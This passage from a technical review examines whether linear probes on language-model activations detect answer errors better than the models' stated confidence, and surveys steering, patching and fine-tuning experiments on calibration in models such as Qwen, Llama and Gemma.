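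*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how much a single fitted number can recover. The study asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the model answered "yes" to every one. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, which looks like evidence of hidden knowledge.

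The difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training. The whole distribution of this difference lay on the "yes" side of zero, with its mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cutoff from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues also reached 81% without labels by placing the cutoff at the median, which they could do because half of the conclusions were valid.

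The probe's remaining lead over the raw scores was 0.076 in this model, 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion one. The output probabilities therefore contained most of the information missing from the yes-or-no answers. The task uses conclusions that the researchers supplied, not the model's own answers, so the result may not apply to error probes.

Yuan and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search, a method of reading the hidden layers without labels. It looks for a direction in the activations that gives consistent verdicts on a statement and its negation. On the mathematics problems where the trained probe had an AUROC2 of 0.953, this direction reached only 0.718, compared with 0.721 for P(True) and 0.674 for stated confidence. Without labels, the hidden layers were hardly more useful than the model's output, though the unsupervised method may simply be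 poor at finding a signal that is there.

A classifier trained on labelled answers can also predict correctness better than a model's own verdict without using activations. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) let models reason before saying whether they could solve a problem. They then trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of this reasoning, such as the number of hedging words. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the classifier predicted correctness with an AUROC2 of 0.706, compared with 0.632 for the model's own verdicts averaged over 20 samples. The classifier did better in four of seven such comparisons.

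The main reply to the objection is that labels only help a probe find a pattern in the activations. They can explain why a probe is better at extracting information, but the information about which new answers are wrong still has to be in the activations. Yuan and colleagues got an AUROC2 of 0.956 with just 20 labelled problems, so the pattern must have been easy to find.

Shuffling the labels addresses the narrower worry that a probe with thousands of weights has fitted chance patterns. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the probe and repeats this many times. Villuri and colleagues shuffled labels among problems with the same logical structure, and the real probe beat the shuffled ones at a significance level of 0.001. But a probe that detects only question difficulty can pass an ordinary shuffling test, because shuffling also breaks the link between difficulty and the labels.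 Shuffling only among answers to the same question would keep that link and make the test stricter.

### The probe may read how hard the question is

A signal can have a high AUROC2 without any information about a particular answer. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A signal that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC2 of 0.81, because three quarters of the right answers are to easy questions and seven eighths of the wrong answers are to hard ones. Within either group, the signal is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

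If the probe measures question difficulty, a probe on another model's activations should do nearly as well, because different models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each probe used the activations at the end of the question to predict whether a particular model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, probes on another model's activations generally did as well as probes on the model's own. Gemma's own activations were slightly better at predicting its results on factual questions, but they were also especially good at predicting the other models' results.

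Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this agreement hid model-specific information, so they also scored the probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On this subset, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine comparisons on factual questions, but not on mathematics.

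The advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 on TriviaQA when averaged over layers, in a comparison that also included the larger Qwen3-32B. For Gemma, which had the largest advantage, the published figures imply an AUROC2 of about 0.53 for its own probe and 0.50 for the best outside one. The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Where two models disagree, one model's success means the other's failure, so any information about the outside model's own success is misleading. But the outside probe can be misled this way only if the activations hold something specific to a model. These probes also used activations from before the model had answered, and a probe on a finished answer might find more.

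Stated confidence may also depend on how hard a question is for models in general. Moran and Whiting compared yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 models on six tests, using factor analysis to measure how much of the variation a single score for each question could explain. On general-knowledge questions from SQuAD, a reading test whose source passages they removed, that score explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models seemed to agree on which questions looked hard and to differ mainly in how readily they said "yes".

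This shared confidence score had a correlation of 0.59 with a similar score for actual performance. The correlation dropped to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only the questions that between 10% and 90% of models got right and between 10% and 90% were confident about. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all the models predicted a model's correctness better than its own judgement did.

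Moran and Whiting then asked whether the more confident of two models was more likely to be right on a question. On SQuAD the rank correlation was very weak (0.037), and it disappeared between models of similar accuracy. They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence judgement paired with that model's own result. The correlation was then much higher, as it would be if each model's confidence identified errors specific to that model. In the unshuffled data, the models' confidence mostly rose and fell on the same questions.

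If both signals mainly track difficulty, a gap between them may only mean that the probe tracks it better. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret their probe this way in *Knowing Without Naming*. They gave six tuned models definitions in English or Chinese and asked for the word. The 0 to 100 ratings that the models gave before trying to name the word predicted failure no better than chance. The probe and three signals based on output probabilities or repeated answers all did better than chance, with AUROC2 values from 0.52 to 0.84. But the average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted failure better than every probe. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend the probe as a practical warning signal and do not treat it as evidence of self-knowledge.

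The models' ratings were also at a disadvantage in predicting naming failures, because the models were asked how confident they were of picking the word from four options, not of naming it. They could often recognise words they failed to name. This mismatch cannot explain the whole gap, since the probability of "yes" in reply to the same question did predict naming failures.

### What a trained signal learns

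*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, the study in which training raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy to 0.73, shows what a signal trained on correctness labels may track. The researchers trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They compared the trained confidence with accuracy, defined as the probability the model gave to the correct option, and with output consistency, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong.

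| Qwen3.5-9B tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions on new topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic close to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Trained confidence followed accuracy more closely when the test questions were close to the training data, but followed output consistency when they were further from it. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic shifted in this way when the researchers tested them on science and medicine.

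Neither pattern requires a hidden record of individual errors. An outside observer could learn from examples which sorts of arithmetic a model gets wrong, and output consistency follows directly from the answer probabilities. On the medical questions, trained confidence was far too high when the model reliably chose the same wrong option. The researchers suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case such errors may leave no internal sign. A probe can therefore outperform stated confidence without detecting anything that answer probability misses, so comparisons of the two should include answer probability.

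### Several answers to the same question

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty more directly. Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-3B produced both right and wrong solutions to 18 of them. For these problems, the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, this difference gives an AUROC2 of about 0.65, compared with 0.95 across different problems. In Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations.

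The probe therefore seems to detect something about individual solutions, but much of its success probably comes from detecting which problems are hard. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe is an exception because it did well even among solutions to the same problem, but it was tested on a task where the model can check its own answer.

Even when a probe compares answers to the same question, the difference it detects may be visible in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) paired right and wrong answers to the same questions and used only the first 48 tokens of each. The probe picked the right answer in 71% of 237 pairs, while a classifier based on word frequencies in the same tokens picked it in 76%. In 78% of the pairs, the right answer reached its final result later than the wrong one, so the probe may have detected signs of a longer solution rather than an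 error.

Villuri and colleagues found that text features had a larger advantage over the probe when models wrote their own conclusions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC2 of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which were easy to recognize from the text. When the researchers instead scored answers by matching keywords, the probe did almost as well as the visible features (0.856 compared with 0.870), but the correctness labels then depended partly on wording.

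Yuan and colleagues have the best evidence that a probe can pick up information that isn't in the text. After the first step of a solution, their probe had an AUROC2 of 0.787, while a word-frequency classifier on the same step reached 0.590. The probe's 95% interval ran from 0.634 to 0.840, so its advantage could be small. Word frequencies also miss most of what makes a mathematical step wrong. A harder test would compare the probe with a language model reading the step, or with a classifier that uses another model's activations on it.

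### Information the model may not use

A probe that passes all these controls shows that the activations contain information about an error, but not that the model relies on that information. Activations also contain by-products of computation, so the probe may be detecting a pattern that does not affect any later output.

Yuan and colleagues describe their error signal as "diagnostic, not causal" because four attempts to use it produced little improvement. In one, they sampled 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. For Qwen2.5-3B, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of the problems. In another attempt, they asked the model to revise its answers. Accuracy fell from 60% to 57% when it revised all of them, and rose by just one percentage point when it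 revised only the wrong ones.

The other two attempts altered activations during generation. Removing the probe's error direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. Blending the activations equally with those from a correct solution reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to zero. That collapse suggests the blend disrupted the model in general, so the result is weak evidence about the error signal.

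These results are weaker evidence about causes than the phrase suggests. Choosing among solutions to the same problem requires information about which of them are correct, and the probe mostly lacks it. The poor result with 12 solutions is therefore also consistent with the probe mainly tracking problem difficulty. A model may also have an internal signal that its answer is wrong without being able to find the right one. Most importantly, all four attempts measured accuracy, while readout failure concerns stated confidence. A signal could influence a model's confidence ratings without improving its answers.

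Goel and colleagues are similarly cautious about their probe, claiming "decodability, not causation". Whenever it detected a planted mistake, they had the model redo the corrupted step. The share of problems on which the probe raised an alarm then fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but the answers did not become correspondingly more accurate. The state the probe detected therefore probably did not directly cause the wrong answers.

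In the forecasting model, by contrast, the probe's output and stated confidence moved together when Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from the prompt or added a false one. Over 1,792 such changes, the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.565, and the shifts were in the same direction 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability but not the written reasoning, and the probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of these. This pattern fits a model that uses its internal signal when stating its confidence, but the article could also have affected the two separately. Only changing the signal itself and then measuring stated confidence would distinguish these explanations.

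### A gap that existed before tuning

Researchers who measure the gap only in a tuned model cannot conclude that tuning caused it, even if the gap remains after every control. The base model may have had the same gap or a larger one.

Villuri and colleagues checked the base versions of two of their tuned models. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B also answered "yes" to nearly everything, although its raw scores separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.91. Those scores averaged 2.6 standard deviations above the cutoff, compared with 4.6 in the tuned version. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the base version's scores were already well centred and its accuracy was 91%, compared with 93% for the tuned version.

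Tuning therefore did not create the small model's failure, and the larger model did not have it before or after tuning. Tuning may have made the small model's bias towards "yes" worse, but the two versions received different prompts. When Villuri and colleagues gave the tuned version the base model's prompt, the AUROC of its raw scores fell to 0.60, so they could not separate the effects of tuning and the prompt.

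## Experiments that alter activations

To find out whether a model uses the error information that a probe detects, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether its stated confidence changes too.

### Steering and patching

In steering, a researcher adds a direction to the activations. If h is the vector of activations for one token at one layer, the model continues its computation with

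$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

where v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. The direction is usually a difference of averages, such as the mean activations for highly rated answers minus the mean for answers with low ratings. If a positive α raises the model's ratings and a negative α lowers them, the direction can influence what the model writes.

Patching copies activations from one run of the model to another. The researcher records a normal run, then damages the input, for example by replacing the answer with an uninformative average, and runs the model again. Copying the activations for one token at one layer from the normal run into the damaged one may restore part of the original behaviour:

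$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{damaged}}}{M_{\text{normal}} - M_{\text{damaged}}},$$

where M is whatever the researcher measures. If a model's confidence is 0.9 in the normal run, 0.1 in the damaged run and 0.3 after patching, the recovery is 25%.

Recovery shows that the copied activations are enough to restore some of the behaviour, but not that they are necessary for it. Ablation tests whether they are necessary by replacing them with an average in an otherwise normal run. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may not use those activations, or it may have the same information at another token.

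Neither method alone shows that the altered activations carry information about errors. A direction that only makes the model write larger numbers would also pass a steering test. Most published experiments also start from stated confidence and look for activations that change it, instead of altering an error signal, as a direct test of readout failure would.

### Directions for accuracy and stated confidence

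Miao and Ungar used separate prompts to ask for a solution, a confidence rating, or both. They trained one probe on activations from the solution-only prompt to predict how often the model was right in 50 attempts. They trained another on activations from the confidence-only prompt to predict the model's confidence rating, from 0 to 100. On new questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in ratings.

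The cosine between the two probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the vectors were almost perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states, and that poor calibration is a readout failure.

These figures come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so any gap they reveal existed before post-training.

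However, near-perpendicular weight vectors are weak evidence that the signals are separate. With 3,584 activations per layer, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.017 above or below zero, so researchers should expect a low cosine unless something makes the two weight vectors align.

Perpendicular weights can also give readings that are closely related. For weight vectors w and v, the covariance of the two readings is

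$$\text{Cov}(w^{\top}h,\; v^{\top}h) = w^{\top}\Sigma v,$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose one probe reads only the first activation and the other reads only the second. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosine is 0. But if the two activations have a correlation of 0.9, so do the two readings. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) includes a more general argument that the angle between two such vectors says nothing about whether the readings are statistically dependent.

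Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and extracted ten directions for each quantity instead of one. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees for random sets. More importantly, the strongest correlation they could find between readings from the two sets was 0.23 to 0.36 at most layers and 0.40 at its highest. When they removed the ten confidence directions from the activations, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. The two signals are therefore related in this model, but only weakly.

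Even this result may add little to what the ratings already show. The confidence probe predicts the ratings so well that its readings are nearly identical to them. If the ratings hardly follow accuracy, the readings of the two probes will usually be nearly unrelated too, whatever the mechanism, so the geometry doesn't explain why the ratings fail to follow accuracy.

### When the model has to solve and rate together

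The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. Miao and Ungar calculated a second pair of directions by subtracting averages, one for highly rated minus low-rated problems and the other for problems the model usually solves minus those it usually fails. With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between these directions reached +0.26 at layer 21, where the probe weights were almost perpendicular. With the joint prompt, the cosine was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

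Miao and Ungar call this reversal the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats its own effort on a hard problem as a sign of confidence. But the joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the different request or from computation that prepares the solution. The result doesn't show that writing out a solution makes a later rating worse.

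### Steering a tuned model with a base model's vector

To obtain a steering vector for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its confidence on each question under 11 framings. In one, they told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. In others, they encouraged it to trust its reasoning, and in the last they added nothing. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25 from those for ratings above 75, then averaged the differences over questions. The table shows the average stated confidence of tuned models steered with vectors from the corresponding base models.

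| Tuned model | α = −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 75.5 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 80.5 | 90.2 |

The base model's vector moved every tuned model's ratings in the expected direction. Miao and Ungar take this as a sign that tuned models are overconfident because they fail to read out a signal they still have.

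The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the vector encodes stated confidence rather than accuracy. Each subtraction compares activations for the same question, so information about the question's difficulty largely cancels out. The remaining vector captures the difference between a model about to write a high number and one about to write a low number, often because the prompt told it to. The transfer could work just as well if tuning had completely removed the accuracy signal. Du and colleagues came closer to testing whether such a signal survives, since their truthfulness direction from the base Llama also steered the tuned versions. But that direction concerned statements supplied by the researchers.

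The added vectors were also large. At α = 0.75, the vector is three quarters as long as a typical activation vector. Miao and Ungar report no comparison with random vectors of the same length. General disruption is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the rise from negative to positive α is orderly. Still, adding a vector this large may take the model far from its normal operation.

Miao and Ungar also used steering to correct ratings. For each question, the accuracy probe estimated the model's chance of being right, and they chose the α that should make the model's rating match that estimate. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The method is practical, although a user could print the probe's estimate directly. The improvement doesn't show that the model can read the signal itself, because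 the probe supplies the estimate from outside.

### Where tuned models store their confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how a model rates its confidence in an answer it has already given, mainly using the tuned model Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contains a quiz question, the model's earlier answer, a new line, and a request to choose one of ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ends with a colon, after which the model writes its rating.

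The newline token right after the answer is important because the model has processed the question and the answer by that point, but not the request for a rating. A token's activations can draw on other tokens through a mechanism called attention, but only on earlier ones. If changing the newline's activations changes the rating, the model must have begun to evaluate its answer before the request. The table compares the newline with the token after it, which served as a control, and with the final colon.

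| Intervention | Newline | Next token | Final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards high or low confidence | Ratings move, most at layers 21–25 | No effect | Ratings move, most at layers 30–35 |
| Restoring activations after damage to the answer | 24.3% of confidence recovered at layer 25 | −1.4% | Nearly full recovery at late layers |
| Ablation | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | No effect | Partial disruption after layer 30 |
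| Inserting activations from another question | Ratings move towards the other question's rating | No effect | The same, at later layers |

These steering pushes were only 6% or 15% as long as a typical activation vector, much smaller than Miao and Ungar's. Inserting activations from another question changed the rating in a direction that depended on the other question's rating. If the newline stored only the content of the answer, the insertion would have disrupted the rating in the same way whether the other question's rating was high or low.

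Kumaran and colleagues traced the path between these tokens by blocking attention. With a short prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking the control token. The model therefore seems to store information from the answer at the newline and retrieve it at the colon. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct path from newline to colon had no effect, probably because the information could also travel through the instructions in between.

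The stored information includes more than the answer's probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and activations at the newline explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues describe this information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the ratings were no better at finding errors than average log-probability, with an AUROC2 of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

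Probes could also predict correctness and the rating from the control token, where no intervention had any effect. The control token's activations therefore contain information that the model doesn't use there.

The main pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, ablating the newline changed nothing, perhaps because the written reasoning contained the same information. All three models are tuned, so the experiments do not show whether a base model stores its confidence the same way.

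### Detecting a wrong answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the newline also matters when a model judges whether its answer is right. Gemma 3 27B accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It distinguished the two with a d' of 1.67 but was strongly biased towards accepting.

A probe at the newline reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the analysis, when predicting which wrong answers the model would reject. The best combination of stated confidence and answer probability reached 0.715. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call stated confidence a "partial, lossy readout" of a richer internal signal.

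However, the probe's target was the model's own verdict, which was wrong for 68% of these answers. The result shows that the verdict was largely settled before the model was asked to check its answer, but not that the activations identify wrong answers much better than stated confidence does. Another probe provides better evidence of unreported information. When the model changed a wrong answer, this probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's outputs did no better than chance. The same test in Qwen2.5-7B gave 0.774 for the probe and 0.568 for the outputs.

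Patching showed that the information at the newline can affect the verdict. Replacing the answer with averages reduced d' from 1.17 to 0.09 on this experiment's questions. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised d' to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. But ablating the newline alone had almost no effect, because the last token of the answer held much of the same information. At layer 27, d' was 0.82 when only that last token was ablated and 0.31 when both were.

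### Confidence as commitment to an answer

A stored evaluation can influence stated confidence without being an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight tuned models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran then compared how well the ratings predicted the two outcomes:

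$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and close to zero for answer probability. A positive gap alone proves little, because if a model withholds every answer it rates below some cutoff, its ratings will predict abstention better than correctness, even if they are only a noisy estimate of correctness.

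Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could predict. In the four models without a reasoning stage, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. Stated confidence therefore seems to include something related to whether a model stands by its answer but not to whether the answer is right. The test depends on answer probability being a good measure of the model's evidence. A general reluctance to discuss some topics could also lower both stated confidence and willingness to answer.

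The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar split. Just after the answer, one probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC2 of 0.66. The cosine similarity between their weights was −0.01. A classifier that combined two kinds of stated confidence with answer probability predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. This is evidence against a large hidden error signal, at least at this token and on these questions.

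Steering gave some evidence of a causal link between stated confidence and abstention. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4 and removed its overlap with the direction for answer probability. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. This test was not practical in Gemma 3 27B, where the two directions had a cosine of about 0.80, so little would have remained. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had already used steering to change how often Gemma 3 abstains. But they built their steering vector from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so an effect on abstention is less surprising.

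*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that P(True) was higher for the same answer when it appeared as the model's own, which supports the idea of commitment with evidence from outputs alone. Kumaran suggests that tuning may reward confidence signals that control caution and style without tying them to correctness. None of these experiments included a base model, so they do not test that explanation.

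### Components that inflate confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* studies wrong answers that a model rated with high confidence, looking for the parts of the network that raise the rating. The researchers mainly used tuned 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one and measured how the raw scores for high ratings changed relative to those for low ratings. To trace the cause of the high ratings, they used cases where the swap sharply lowered the model's confidence.

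In both models, the preference for high numbers came mainly from a small set of feed-forward blocks and attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of this preference on two sets of factual questions. The components were largely the same across question sets, but they overlapped little with those that retrieve the answer.

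The researchers next tested whether these components respond to the truth of an answer. In Qwen, they replaced the wrong answer with four kinds of substitute.

| Substitute answer | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|
| The right answer | −8.50 |
| The right answer in other words | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | −8.68 |

All four lowered confidence by about the same amount, so the components seem to respond to whether the answer is the model's own, not whether it is true. However, the experiment included only cases in which the right answer lowered confidence. In other cases the right answer raised confidence, and the most important components were entirely different. The models may therefore have another mechanism by which a correct answer raises stated confidence.

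Steering ten of the components greatly improved calibration, reducing Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020 on one set of factual questions. Fitting a simple curve that maps ratings to accuracy, without changing the activations, reduced it to 0.008.

Much of the gain could come from lowering all the ratings. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), fell from 0.495 to 0.161. A model that got 20% of its answers right and gave every answer 20% confidence would score 0.16, even though identical ratings are useless for finding errors. A slightly weaker push gave Llama a higher ECE (0.063) but a lower Brier score (0.146), so the stronger push seems to have removed some of the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers.

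### Why the accounts differ

In one account, a model evaluates its answer, stores the result and reads it when stating its confidence. In the other, stated confidence depends little on accuracy. Both can be true if the stored evaluation is only loosely related to correctness, as Kumaran's results on commitment suggest. The model would then report its evaluation fairly faithfully, but the evaluation would be a poor guide to its errors.

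Model size explains little of the disagreement. Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found both confidence stored at the newline and components that inflate confidence. Directions for correctness and commitment were also nearly perpendicular in Gemma 4 31B, which is much larger than any model Miao and Ungar tested.

Token position is a more likely explanation. Miao and Ungar recorded activations before the model answered, and their accuracy probe predicted the model's average success on a question, whereas the newline experiments concern one finished answer. In Gemma 3 27B, interventions at the last token before the answer did not affect the later rating. In Gemma 4 31B, a correctness probe scored 0.53 at the end of the question and 0.66 after the answer. Miao and Ungar's activations could not have contained an evaluation that forms while the model writes its answer or just afterwards.

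The prompts may matter too. Miao and Ungar's steering vector comes from instructions to be cautious or confident, and the study of stored confidence did not test such instructions. They could change the evaluation at the newline or only the final step that turns it into a number. Researchers could test this by giving Gemma the cautious and confident prompts, then replacing its newline activations with those from a neutral run.

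The remaining difference is tuning, since Miao and Ungar's main geometric results come from a base model, while every experiment on stored confidence used tuned models. Tuning might therefore have connected stated confidence to an evaluation that the base model's stated confidence does not reflect, but position and prompt also differ. To test this directly, a researcher could give the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B the same finished answers and insert newline activations from other questions, provided that the base model's ratings vary enough. If the ratings changed with the inserted activations only in the tuned version, tuning would have linked the evaluation to the stated confidence rather than separated them.

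## Experiments that retrain the model to report its errors

Researchers can retrain the model to state its confidence better instead of altering its activations while it runs. They train it briefly on examples with informative confidence ratings, then check whether its ratings on new questions separate right answers from wrong ones. If brief training makes stated confidence as informative as a probe, the information was probably already available in the model, as the readout-failure hypothesis predicts.

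However, the training examples can also teach the model something new. Suppose a model has no signal of its own errors, but is usually right about geography and usually wrong about chemistry. It could learn from labelled examples to rate every geography answer high and every chemistry answer low. Its AUROC2 would rise, although it had only learned which subject is harder for it. Tests on new subjects, response formats and facts can help to show whether the model learned a rule like this or learned to report an existing error signal, because a rule about chemistry wouldn't help it rate its answers about law.

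### Training on probe scores

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) tests the readout-failure hypothesis with eight tuned models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%, while probes on seven of the eight had AUROC2 values of 0.76 to 0.88. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the model's activations to predict whether its answers are right.
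2. Turn the probe's score for each training answer into a confidence target. A score of 0.35, for example, could become 35%.
3. Fine-tune the model with LoRA to state the target as its confidence.
4. Remove the probe and test the model's own confidence on new questions.

In the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's sensitivity. Cacioli repeated the training six times with different random seeds for three smaller models. AUROC2 averaged 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B, and varied little between runs.

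The result was weaker at 70 billion parameters, where even two-stage training closed only 66% of the gap to the probe, reaching an AUROC2 of 0.797. This figure also comes from the probabilities the model gave to the possible confidence tokens, not from the number it wrote. If a model gives "95" a probability of 0.6 and "60" a probability of 0.4, it will usually write 95, but the average of the two is 81. The average can distinguish between answers with the same written rating, but a user who sees only the text cannot use it.

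### Recovery above 100%

When a model is trained to match a probe's scores, its ratings can become more informative than those scores, because the probe does not extract all the information in the activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of activations, usually from one layer, while the model can combine information from many layers and tokens. Training on many examples can also average out errors in the probe's scores.

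Suppose the evidence for right and wrong answers differs by 1.5 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC2 of 0.86. A probe reads this evidence with added noise that has half the evidence's variance, so the probe's AUROC2 is only 0.81. If the model learns the evidence and not the noise, its ratings reach 0.86. That is 106% of the probe's AUROC2, or 116% counting only the part above chance.

Recovery above 100% could also mean that the model learned something new from the targets, such as which topics it tends to get wrong. Fine-tuning may also change the model's answers, and the new errors may be easier to recognise. A figure of 115% therefore shows that the ratings contain more information than this probe extracted, but some of that information may not have been in the model before retraining.

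### Where retraining acts

Cacioli patched the position where the model produces its confidence. The patches had an effect of 91% in one direction and 89% in the other, and left 83% of the answers unchanged. The effect grew almost steadily from early to late layers. Patching a token in the middle of the question had no such effect. Cacioli concludes that poor stated confidence is a routing problem, in which information about errors exists but does not reach the confidence tokens. The patching did not identify the components responsible.

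These results fit the routing explanation, but they would also fit a newly learned skill. When a model writes a number, the late activations at that position largely determine it, whatever information went into them. A rule such as "be less confident about chemistry" would also have to affect the number through activations at that position.

The choice of trained weights also doesn't show whether the fine-tuning redirected existing information or added new features. It could have done either, because it changed both the attention keys, which help determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the feed-forward blocks, which can compute new features.

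### The failure on Gemma 3 4B

Cacioli's earlier attempt, a preregistered study of Gemma 3 4B, failed. It took the confidence targets from repeated answers instead of a probe. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then removed every question whose most common answer was wrong, so that the model would not learn to repeat wrong answers.

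The filter also removed nearly all the low targets. Of the 1,107 questions that remained, 963 had a target of 95%, so the model could fit most of the examples by always writing 95. After training, the model's AUROC2 fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The preregistered rules required Cacioli to stop.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the preregistered plan. AUROC2 rose to 0.774, not far below the 0.805 of a last-layer probe on the original model. The trained model gave almost every answer one of two ratings. It was right on 77.1% of the 498 answers it rated at 95% and on 22.3% of the 494 it rated at 5%. Its accuracy was 49.7%, again lower than before training.

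As a control, Cacioli trained another copy of the model with the same targets shuffled among the questions. This copy fitted its training examples about equally well, but its AUROC2 on new questions was 0.501. The improvement therefore depended on the link between questions and targets, not just on practice at writing confidence ratings. Like other shuffling tests, the control doesn't rule out the chemistry explanation. Cacioli found no reliable improvement within groups of questions of similar difficulty.

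The targets contained outside information about which questions the model gets wrong, because counting how many of the ten sampled answers were right requires knowing the correct answers. The repair therefore does not show that the model already had that information. Cacioli, however, describes the targets as derived from the model's own sampling rather than from an outside source of correct answers.

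The retrained model also seemed to improve on MMLU, which was not in its training data. AUROC2 rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. Training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to have taught the model so much about other subjects, and a separate study of the tuned Gemma 3 4B measured only 57% to 58% accuracy on MMLU. The retrained model wrote its answers in a different format, and Cacioli scored them with a different program. The scoring may therefore explain part of the gain, so the MMLU result is weak evidence that the trained confidence transfers to new subjects.

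### Self-distillation in reasoning models

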